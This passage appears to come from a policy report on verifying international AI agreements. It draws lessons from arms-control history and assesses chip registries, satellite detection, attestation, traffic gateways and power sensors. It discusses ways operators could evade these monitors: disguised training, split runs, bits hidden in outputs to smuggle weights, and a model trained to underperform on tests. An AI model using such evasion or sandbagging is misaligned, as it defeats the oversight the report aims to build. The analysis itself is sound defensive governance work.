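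It also helped that seismic stations can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, so most of the stations can be in countries that are glad to host them. Seismic data are also useful for studying earthquakes. Nobody can detect a training run from a neighbouring country in this way. An AI commission could build a shared database of chip sales or a laboratory for testing monitoring devices, but it would still have to persuade governments to let the devices into their data centres.

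The missing legal powers now matter most for very small explosions. The treaty's drafters expected that sensors alone would not be enough to verify these, so they gave members a right to request short-notice inspections. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Questions Russian CTBT Compliance*, members can use that right only after the treaty enters into force. In 2020 the US State Department concluded that Russia had carried out experiments that released nuclear energy. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, treats this as evidence of cheating. Arms Control Wonk (2019) is more sceptical and recalls an earlier charge against Russia that rested partly on seismic signals from what turned out to be a small earthquake. An inspection might settle the dispute, but nobody can order one while the treaty is not in force.

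Governments could have avoided some of this trouble by lowering the limit in stages. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment described a treaty that would begin with a limit of 10 kilotons, which existing methods could monitor well. The parties would immediately build a network good enough to monitor a limit of 1 or 2 kilotons, then lower the limit once experience showed that the network worked. Governments instead went from 150 kilotons to zero in 1996, which leaves some explosions too small for remote sensors to rule out. They could reasonably accept this if they thought such tests had little military value.

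### Chemical weapons: rehearsing on one's own plants

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention also prepared before they had any powers, but they mostly tested procedures. In the late 1980s, governments began holding trial inspections at their own chemical plants and reporting the results to the talks in Geneva. Britain practised short-notice inspections at its own military sites. These trials helped develop "managed access", under which the host may cover equipment or switch off screens but must then answer the inspectors' question another way. This method, which became part of the convention, is a practical response to the conflict between access and secrecy that theorists describe.

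The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. During those four years, a preparatory commission in The Hague recruited and trained inspectors and chose their equipment, so the OPCW, the convention's inspectorate, could start work within weeks of the convention taking effect. In July 2023, the OPCW confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed.

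The Chemical Weapons Convention has a worse record on weapons that states did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons afterwards. No member has requested a challenge inspection, so there is no evidence of how well one would work against a state determined to hide something.

Trial inspections look easy to arrange for AI, because a government needs no treaty to invite a mock inspection team into one of its own data centres. But chemists already had reliable ways to identify nerve agents in a sample, so the chemical weapons trials showed how to use existing instruments without exposing too many secrets. A trial in an AI data centre would more often reveal that the right instrument does not exist, which is useful to know but much further from a treaty. The chemical negotiators also worked in favourable political conditions. The Cold War was ending, Iraq had recently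 used poison gas, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy most of their own stocks.

### Biological weapons: a ban with almost nothing behind it

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It bans the weapons outright but does not provide for inspectors or require routine declarations. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union joined and secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

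Governments then tried to add verification. In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts known as VEREX assessed 21 possible measures, from satellite images to sampling inside laboratories. It concluded that no single measure would be enough but that combinations could help. From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol with declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose secrets of the US biodefence programme and US companies.

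The talks have never fully recovered. In 2022 the members set up a working group on strengthening the convention, including its verification, but the group's first three years of meetings produced no inspection system. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of passing a rule first and hoping that the means of checking it will follow. Neither it nor the CTBT has a strong agency, but the test-ban commission has a budget, technical staff and a list of stations to build, while the biological convention has had only a support office with a handful of employees since 2006. This suggests that an agency can develop tools without inspection rights, but that it needs money and a defined job to do so.

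A ban on biological weapons is also harder to verify. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also make a weapon, and a dangerous quantity may fit in a small room. Even a well-funded commission founded in 1972 might not have solved this problem in 50 years.

### Warhead checks: everything ready except the governments

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted inspectors to confirm that plutonium removed from weapons stayed out of them, even while it was still in a shape that would reveal a weapon's design. To keep that design secret, engineers devised an "information barrier". A radiation detector measures the sealed container, a computer compares the result with agreed criteria, which might include a minimum mass of weapons-grade plutonium, and the inspector sees only a red or green light.

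Lawyers prepared a model agreement at the same time. In 2002 the three parties declared the work finished, but the United States and Russia never put any material under the system. The leaders who had started the project had left office, and neither successor had much interest in international checks on former weapons material. Technical problems also remained, since each side had to be sure that the other had not tampered with the device. More work might have solved those problems if anyone had wanted the result.

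Hibbs (2024), in *IAEA Safeguards and Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, suggests that the work could still guide the IAEA's part in any future disarmament. Hibbs also describes an alternative in which a separate body first removes or masks the material's secret features, so that the IAEA handles only what it may safely see. Verification tools can become outdated while they wait to be used. A 2002 design for checking plutonium is probably still sound in principle, because plutonium has not changed, but a device built in 2026 to monitor AI chips could be obsolete within a few hardware generations.

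### The cases side by side

| Case | Order | Who paid for the tools | Outcome | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited ban, 1963 | Treaty covered only what governments could already check | US Defense Department, mostly afterwards | Underground tests continued | The armed forces wanted to keep testing |
| Threshold ban, 1974–90 | Limit first, calibration 14 years later | US and Soviet governments, plus a private group | False accusations, then ratification | Opponents used measurement doubts to delay a full ban, and Gorbachev changed relations |
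| Comprehensive ban, from 1976 | Trials, then treaty text, then network | National research budgets, then all signatories | Working sensors, no inspections | Explosions are detectable from abroad |
| Chemical weapons, 1980s–97 | Trial inspections, then powers | Governments at their own sites, then members | Declared stockpiles destroyed | Mature chemistry and the end of the Cold War |
| Biological weapons, from 1972 | Ban first, study 20 years later | Hardly anyone | Undetected Soviet programme, failed protocol | Biology is hard to verify in any order |
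| Warhead checks, 1996–2002 | Tools and legal text together | The three parties | Never used | Governments lost interest |

These cases are too few to show that one order works best. The order varied from case to case, but so did the difficulty of the measurement, the funding and the politics. The cases also influenced one another. Seismologists in the 1990s used what Vela had funded, and negotiators carried ideas from one treaty to the next.

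A larger sample would be hard to find, since Baker counts a little over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War and only two major ones in other fields. Among the nuclear agreements, each of the strongest verification systems followed a weaker one. This fits the idea of starting verification early and strengthening it over time, but the same pattern would appear if governments accepted strong checks only after relations had improved.

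The sample is also selective, because historians write about talks that reached a treaty or failed conspicuously. If officials privately dropped an idea because nobody could verify it, they probably left little trace, so these cases may understate how often a lack of verification tools prevents an agreement. The comparison among the three test bans is somewhat more reliable than the others, because the governments and the basic science stayed much the same while the tools improved. Even there, a complete ban came almost 30 years after monitoring reached the standard that the United States had once demanded.

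## Engineering studies: counting AI chips and computation

Compute accounting is the nearest AI equivalent of nuclear material accountancy. An agency would have to track new chips as they leave the factory, find the chips that already exist, and measure what the known chips are doing. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten sorted the policies from eight proposals for AI agreements into these three steps. They found that the proposals concentrate on controlling known chips, although finding hidden chips is the step most likely to fail.

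### Tracking new chips

Tracking chips is probably the easiest step, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory used with them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a handful of factories could record each chip's serial number and follow it through testing and packaging to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today. They point out that governments could halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track, and that a secret factory would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

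The inspectors would need access in China too. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power there, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

American export controls show what can happen when nobody tracks chips after the sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide largely because the share of smuggling that is detected is unknown.

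One case resembles a nuclear material balance. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. That leaves some 50,000 chips unexplained. As with the plutonium at Tokai, the gap does not prove that anyone diverted chips, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China.

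### Finding the existing chips

Koopmanschap and Barten report a total of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of them to a named company and located the facilities that held about 15%. The data come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales and ownership from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press.

"Chips" is slightly misleading here, because the figures appear to be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compares each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of an H100, so a chip that is twice as fast counts as two. Epoch puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Anyone counting physical chips in a data centre could get a very different number. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips, with the computing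 power of 2 million H100s, as Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

The 15% is also out of date. It probably comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), when 13 large American data centres held about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered. The same 2.5 million would be only 12% of a total of 20.2 million. According to Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026), by July 2026 Epoch was tracking more than 60 sites with capacity equal to about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, though that figure includes sites still under construction. Epoch AI now covers 99 sites.

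The total has also grown since the end of 2025, when it was 20 million. The computing power sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

### The chip balance beside the plutonium balance

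The table compares the chip figures with those for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant. For AI, the "amount that matters" is 10,000 H100s, which could carry out a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

| | Plutonium at Rokkasho | The world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in the books | 8,000 kg a year | 20.2 million H100-equivalents |
| Source of that figure | The operator's measurements, which inspectors check | Outside estimates from sales and company accounts |
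| Physical inventory | About once a year | Never taken |
| Amount that matters | 8 kg | 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Share of the total | 0.1% | 0.05% |

In both cases, inspectors are looking for a tiny part of a large stock. If the chip total had a 1% error, then by the formula used for Rokkasho, inspectors could reliably detect only losses of at least 665,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 66 such runs. The real error is larger. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only the five main chip designers, does not subtract retired chips, and gives 90% ranges that mostly span a factor of two. In April 2026, Epoch AI also discovered that it had counted about 1 million of Oracle's H100-equivalents twice (Epoch AI, 2026).

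However, these errors come from estimating from outside, and an agency with legal powers could remove many of them. Chips are separate items with serial numbers, like the fuel assemblies at a power reactor, so a complete registry should match a physical count exactly. A legal right to demand records would therefore improve the accuracy of the count more than a new instrument would.

The 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner cannot yet be called "missing", because material unaccounted for (MUF) can be calculated only after a physical inventory, and nobody has taken one for chips. About 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI groups together, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller cloud companies, state-backed projects, research laboratories and businesses. Epoch AI notes that one of these cloud companies, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts (MW) of active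 data centres, which are not hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would identify most of the owners and leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Their figure is a rough guess, and is about the same size as the Oracle mistake.

A chip with a known buyer may be the more worrying case. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China through a pass-through company. If the accusation is true, a ledger of first sales would have listed a buyer for every chip but missed the transfer to China.

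Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips. OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but owned very few, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For China, the answer depends heavily on the definition:

- Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, leaving out smuggled chips.
- About 10% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.
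- China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents if one adds smuggled chips and computing that its companies rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. That would be 14% of a world total of 20 million.

Negotiators would have to decide which of these a country must declare.

### What satellites can find

Epoch finds most of its sites through announcements, news reports and databases, then uses satellite images and building permits to work out their size. Cooling equipment is the most useful clue. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of space, but it gives off about 10 MW of heat, and removing that heat usually requires an array of cooling towers or large chillers. Such an array stands out on a small building, since only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

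An operator can cool 1,000 H100s with air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW and may fail below that. The evidence for the exact cut-off is thin. It comes from one program for recognising data centres, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, so the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. An intelligence agency with better images might do well in that range.

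None of this accounts for an operator who hides the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal 10,000 H100s. They think concealing 100,000 would be difficult, but they cannot rule it out. Electricity records could provide a second clue, because data centres draw power steadily day and night. But so do aluminium smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines, and a state can generate power on site. Vibration or noise sensors can help confirm a suspicion about a building, but inspectors have to know which building to put them near.

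### How much computation fits in a small site

At 40% of their peak speed, 1,000 H100s perform about 10^24 FLOP in a month. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs larger than that. A state could exceed that limit in about a month by running these chips at a 1 MW site, which satellites would probably miss.

A patient state needs even fewer chips.

| Limit (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in a month | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Could satellites find an undisguised site? |
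|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 80 | No |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 800 | Only just, and only for the month-long run |
| 10^26 | 100,000 | 8,000 | Yes for the month-long run, doubtful for the year-long one |
| 10^27 | 1 million | 80,000 | Yes |

Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined set their ban at 10^27, where satellites would be a strong check. The year-long runs may be less of a threat than they look, since a secret model could be out of date by the time it is trained. Still, a treaty with a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 could not depend on satellites alone.

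Satellites also could not enforce Scher and colleagues' cap of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so inspectors would have to rely on the chip registry. The registry would also make the search for hidden sites temporary, because if every new chip went to a monitored facility, inspectors would only have to find the chips that existed when the agreement began.

### Checking a random sample

Inspectors who have a complete list of chips do not need to check them all. Suppose a country declares a million H100s and is using 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden training run. A chip picked at random has a 99% chance of not being used in the run. The chance that 300 such chips are all unused in the run is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors who check 300 have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that is being used in it.

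Inspectors need a larger sample when forbidden work uses a smaller share of a country's chips. If the United States had 72% of Epoch's 2025 total, it might have 14 million H100-equivalents. The same 10,000 chips would then be only 0.07% of the stock, and inspectors would have to check about 4,200. They would also need a reliable way to tell what each chip had been doing. If a check recognised forbidden work only 40% of the time, 300 checks in the smaller country would have a 70% chance of detecting it. If the state left the chips used for forbidden work off its list, inspectors could check every listed chip and find nothing.

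This approach goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which describes a way to make each chip keep evidence of its work. At random moments, software built into the chip would copy the part of the AI model in the chip's memory and compute a short code from it. The code would act as a fingerprint, because no other data would plausibly produce it. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

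An inspector would later choose a chip, confirm its serial number, check for tampering and read the stored fingerprints. The developer would then have to produce a training record that accounted for each fingerprint. Shavit expects that a dishonest developer would find it very hard to invent a different training run that led to exactly the same fingerprints.

The physical inspection is necessary because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features, though most ways of doing so leave visible damage. The operator could send the chosen chips to a neutral site, so the inspector would not have to enter the data centre. This might make the checks much easier for a nervous government to accept.

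Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A training run of 10^25 FLOP spread over a month would occupy about 1,270 chips at full speed, or 0.013% of the total. If each chip saved a fingerprint every ten days on average, 95% of the chips used in the run would hold at least one fingerprint from it. To have a 90% chance of finding such a chip, inspectors would have to check about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

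The estimate holds up fairly well with newer figures. Shavit's 10 million chips equal 30 million H100s, and a stock of 50 million would raise the number of inspectors to about 390. But real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of a chip's peak speed, so they occupy more chips and are easier to find, which lowers the number to about 155. A limit of 10^24 would require ten times as many inspectors.

The harder problems are technical. The built-in software would have to identify which part of the memory held the model and detect whether the chip was training a model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Inspectors could not check a training record by repeating the whole run, because that would take as much computation as the original and might not give identical results. The scheme also reliably catches only runs of at least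 twice the limit, because a fingerprint taken before a run passes the limit does not show a violation. Shavit presents the scheme as a list of problems to solve, and engineers have since built prototype solutions to some of them, such as signed reports from the chip.

### Recognising training from outside

Inspectors could also try to recognise a training run by its characteristic pattern of power, network and memory use, without reading the contents of the chip's memory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software trained to recognise such patterns identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model.

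That result applies to cooperative operators. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested the method on operators who deliberately make training look like other work, and that accuracy falls when they divide a run among several cloud companies. It is also unclear how much efficiency an operator would lose by disguising training. If the disguise halved training speed, the operator would need twice as many chips to finish the same run in the same time, so the method would be useful even though it could be fooled.

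Even 95% accuracy in distinguishing training from other work may not be enough when most operators comply. If the accuracy is the same for both kinds of work, and one in every 1,000 jobs declared as something else is secretly training, inspectors would get more than 50 false alarms for each hidden training job they detect.

Large AI companies train models all the time, so an inspector would also have to tell a forbidden run from many permitted experiments, which is harder than telling training from other computation. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers. If that split still held at the end of the year, a forbidden run on 10,000 H100s would have used only about 1% of the R&D half.

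Power use alone is a weak signal of smaller training runs. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is similar to the demand of many ordinary businesses. According to Ansari, no published study has measured how often power monitoring would wrongly flag other work as training.

### A limit that loses its meaning

An agreement might set a FLOP limit because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose the computation needed for some dangerous ability fell by two-thirds each year. A month-long run that needed 100,000 H100s would need about 11,000 after two years and 1,200 after four. Satellite images would almost certainly reveal the original site, but probably not the one needed four years later. Koopmanschap and Barten do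 not estimate this rate, but they expect that negotiators will have to keep lowering the limit.

There is also pressure to raise the limit, because the computation behind the leading models has doubled about every six months and a fixed limit covers more and more of them. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European Union's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP for this reason. Shavit thinks the most worrying training runs may be those near the frontier, which should stay large enough to find. This seems right for an agreement that slows the leading companies, but it offers little help to one that tries to prevent anyone from developing a particular ability.

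Distributed training causes a different problem. Developers are learning to train one model at several sites with slower connections between them, so a state could replace one site of 10,000 H100s with ten sites of 1,000, each too small to detect by satellite. Random sampling would be less affected. If all ten sites were on the list, splitting the run would not change the number of chips used in the violation or the chance of picking one. However, inspectors would have to sample across companies, since a government could make several firms contribute to one run.

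A limit on training also misses the computation used to adapt and run a model afterwards. Scher and colleagues would ban additional training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, an amount that 100 H100s in a container can perform in a month. Running models has no such simple figure. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. An agency that counted only chip speeds would have missed much of that increase.

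### Powers an agency could use now

An agency could already demand declarations of large data centres and catch many omissions. Epoch compiled its list without any right to enter a site or demand a document. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one independent check for future AI agreements, because company publications alone are not enough. The duty to declare could extend to sites below 10 MW, but for those sites the agency would depend more on sales records, informants and short-notice visits.

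The agency could also require developers to declare the computation used in each large training run. Cloud companies already record chip types, chip-hours and power use for billing, and inspectors could compare these records with the declaration. They could spot a large inconsistency, but could not yet tell whether a run was slightly above or below the limit. According to Ansari, the European Union, the United States and Britain also lack an independent technical way to verify reported training totals.

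Counting chips at declared sites would need little new technology, since inspectors could match serial numbers with a registry. The registry would be most useful if it started early, because chips would be easier to register at the factory than to find later, and on the growth rate above, about 30 million H100-equivalents would enter the market in 2026 alone. A registry that started late could still cover most computing power, because new chips would soon outnumber the old ones. If inspectors registered every chip made from 2027 onwards and sales kept growing at the same rate, the older chips would make up about 16% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2028, which is still some 50 million H100-equivalents.

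## Prototype tests: proving what AI hardware is doing

A chip registry can show where a country's chips should be, but not what they are computing. To find out, inspectors could have the chips produce signed evidence about themselves, or measure network traffic and power use from outside the chips. Signed evidence is easy to collect, but inspectors have to trust the chipmaker. They need much less of that trust if they measure from outside, though someone has to install equipment in the country's data centres.

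### Attestation, step by step

Hardware attestation uses a secret key inside the chip to sign a report on the software it is running.

1. In the factory, the manufacturer fixes the key in the chip and issues a certificate for a matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but making one takes the secret key.
2. As the machine starts, it computes a hash, a short code that acts as a fingerprint, for each piece of software it loads.
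3. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the hashes, so the operator cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.

If everything matches, the verifier knows that the holder of a genuine chip's key signed a report listing approved software, but not whether that software has a flaw or what other chips at the site are doing.

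The verifier also has to trust that the manufacturer built the chip as described and kept no copies of the keys, and that whoever approved the software understood it. China would therefore be relying on Nvidia, and the United States on Huawei. Researchers have also weakened commercial attestation with physical attacks, which is a serious problem when the party suspected of cheating has physical access to the chips.

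Attestation could support claims about what work AI hardware is doing, as well as which software version it runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a scheme in which an operator loading a job would declare whether the job trains a model or runs one, and where in memory the model and data would be stored. Attested system software would then either check the declaration or keep certified logs for a later check.

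A large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips, so the protection has to cover the connections between them. Nvidia's confidential computing feature encrypts a customer's data so that the machine's owner cannot read it, and attests that the protection is on. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) that the feature did not yet support jobs on several GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia makes), but that Nvidia had suggested the next generation would. In January 2026, Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin racks would extend the protection across 72 GPUs. In April 2026, Ansari still treated confidential computing as suited mainly to single-GPU checks. Even with the new racks, a job on 10,000 GPUs would span about 140 racks.

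### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip that can sign messages can also help prove where it is. A trusted "landmark" server sends it a random number and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be less than 100 km away. The operator can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

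*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how several landmarks can narrow down the area, although delays are hard to convert into distances because cables rarely run straight. Each extra millisecond of routing loosens the limit by 100 km. The method needs little new hardware. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), manufacturers could add it with a firmware update, and someone would have to set up landmark servers near the main data-centre hubs.

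*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary in favour of tracking, says that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with that radius around central Singapore includes the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru. At that accuracy, the method would show that a chip was outside China, but not which building it was in.

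Nvidia is starting to use location checks commercially. On 30 November 2026, it said that "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software combines server data with signal delays and covers more than 100,000 GPUs (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). That is probably 1% or less of the world's AI computing power, and Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

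For an international agency, the main weakness is that a smuggler can leave a chip disconnected. Inspectors would know the chip was missing because it failed to respond, but they would still have to find it.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring such checks before anyone has settled how to do them. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" at the time. The department could choose location signals, periodic audits at the buyer's site or another method.

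The bill is not yet law. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval needed, and Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century.

Industry statements have been a poor guide to what is feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). He has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia's announcement three days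 before Scott's decision makes Foster's account more believable.

The bill is modest evidence for settling authority early, since a legal deadline gives manufacturers a reason to finish a tool. It works because the US government can give orders to Nvidia. An international agency could not give orders to a chipmaker unless the chipmaker's own government cooperated. The audit option also shows that a legal detail can make a good tool ineffective. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a company could move its chips before the auditors arrived.

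### A sealed processor beside the chip

Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious device in a report for ARIA, a British government research agency. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", and everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through that processor. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip.

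The processors on different chips could combine their records into a single signed statement, for example that training a model took less than a stated amount of computation. The other side would not learn the exact figure or the training method. The processors could also run an agreed test on a model without revealing the model, though Petrie and colleagues warn that a developer might train the model to underperform on it.

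The device could also enforce rules. Its owner, or a group of states, could program it to block training above a limit, and it could stop the chip from working if nobody installed an update for three months. Because the device would be programmable, engineers could start work on the hardware before diplomats had agreed on the rules. But governments would have to agree on who controlled the updates before they let such chips into important data centres.

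Both sides would also have to trust the new processor. Petrie and colleagues want the design open for anyone to inspect and the supply chain monitored to every party's satisfaction. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much the processor would slow the chip down, and lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still lack working prototypes.

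### Recording traffic and rerunning a sample

Inspectors could avoid having to trust the other side's chips by recording the data that enters and leaves the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway device for every cable that connects the computers to the outside world.

The gateway hashes each batch of traffic and sends the inspectors only the hashes, while the operator keeps the traffic. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching questions and answers to a separate cluster that both sides trust. That cluster runs the model again and checks whether the output gives the same hash.

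The design is meant to let each side check any part of the gateway it distrusts. An optical splitter, which simply divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. To stop the operator from hiding information in the unused parts of messages or in their timing, the gateway overwrites those parts and sends messages on a fixed schedule.

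The hashes could leak secrets. If each one covered a single token, inspectors could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and find the one that matched. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together. Either fix would take fairly little effort and would address one of the fears that make governments refuse monitoring.

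The running costs look small. On pessimistic assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would send out 40 gigabytes of data a second. Storing a year of this data would take 1,260 petabytes of disk space, costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

Random checks would also take little effort. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. But an operator who wanted to smuggle out a finished model would need far fewer false records. At the data rate above, a one-terabyte model would fill about 0.03% of one day's records, so inspectors would have to check about 10,400 records a day for a 95% chance of catching it. Spreading the theft over a year would not help the operator, because inspectors would check every day.

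Sampling cannot catch information hidden in answers that pass the check. The same model can give slightly different results on two runs because of how chips round numbers, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The best remedy is to make the results exactly repeatable. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software intended to do this for a leading model, which may reduce how much an operator could hide.

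The gateway also misses work whose results never leave the cluster. A company could secretly train a model and use it in the same building to design the next one. This is a serious gap for an agreement on automated AI research. To close it, inspectors would have to account for nearly all the cluster's computing time or record traffic between the chips as well.

So far this exists as a design and a small software simulation, which handled 39 megabits a second. The data centre in the example would need about 8,000 times that, but speed is probably not the main obstacle, since engineers have built similar filtering equipment for links of 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

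Memory wiping could complement the recordings. A long training run has to keep its partly trained model somewhere, so regular wipes would destroy its progress. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes a wipe included in Nvidia's confidential computing, in which a security processor on the chip accepts only signed commands to overwrite memory. An inspector who distrusts the chip could instead send enough random data to fill its memory and ask for all of it back. If a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory returns all 80 gigabytes of that data, it has no space for a hidden model. But the inspector has to know the true size of the memory and stop the operator from storing the model on another machine during the test.

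### What a power meter can reveal

Power sensors are simpler to install than traffic recorders, and in 2026 researchers began to test them against operators who disguise their work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. Their software distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. They then tried four disguises, each time testing a detector that had not been trained on that disguise. The detectors caught at least 99% of the training under three disguises and did worse on the fourth.

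*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98% accuracy at detecting training from the chips' own counters, but one way of disguising the training cut the detection rate to 43%. Inspectors would also have to trust those counters.

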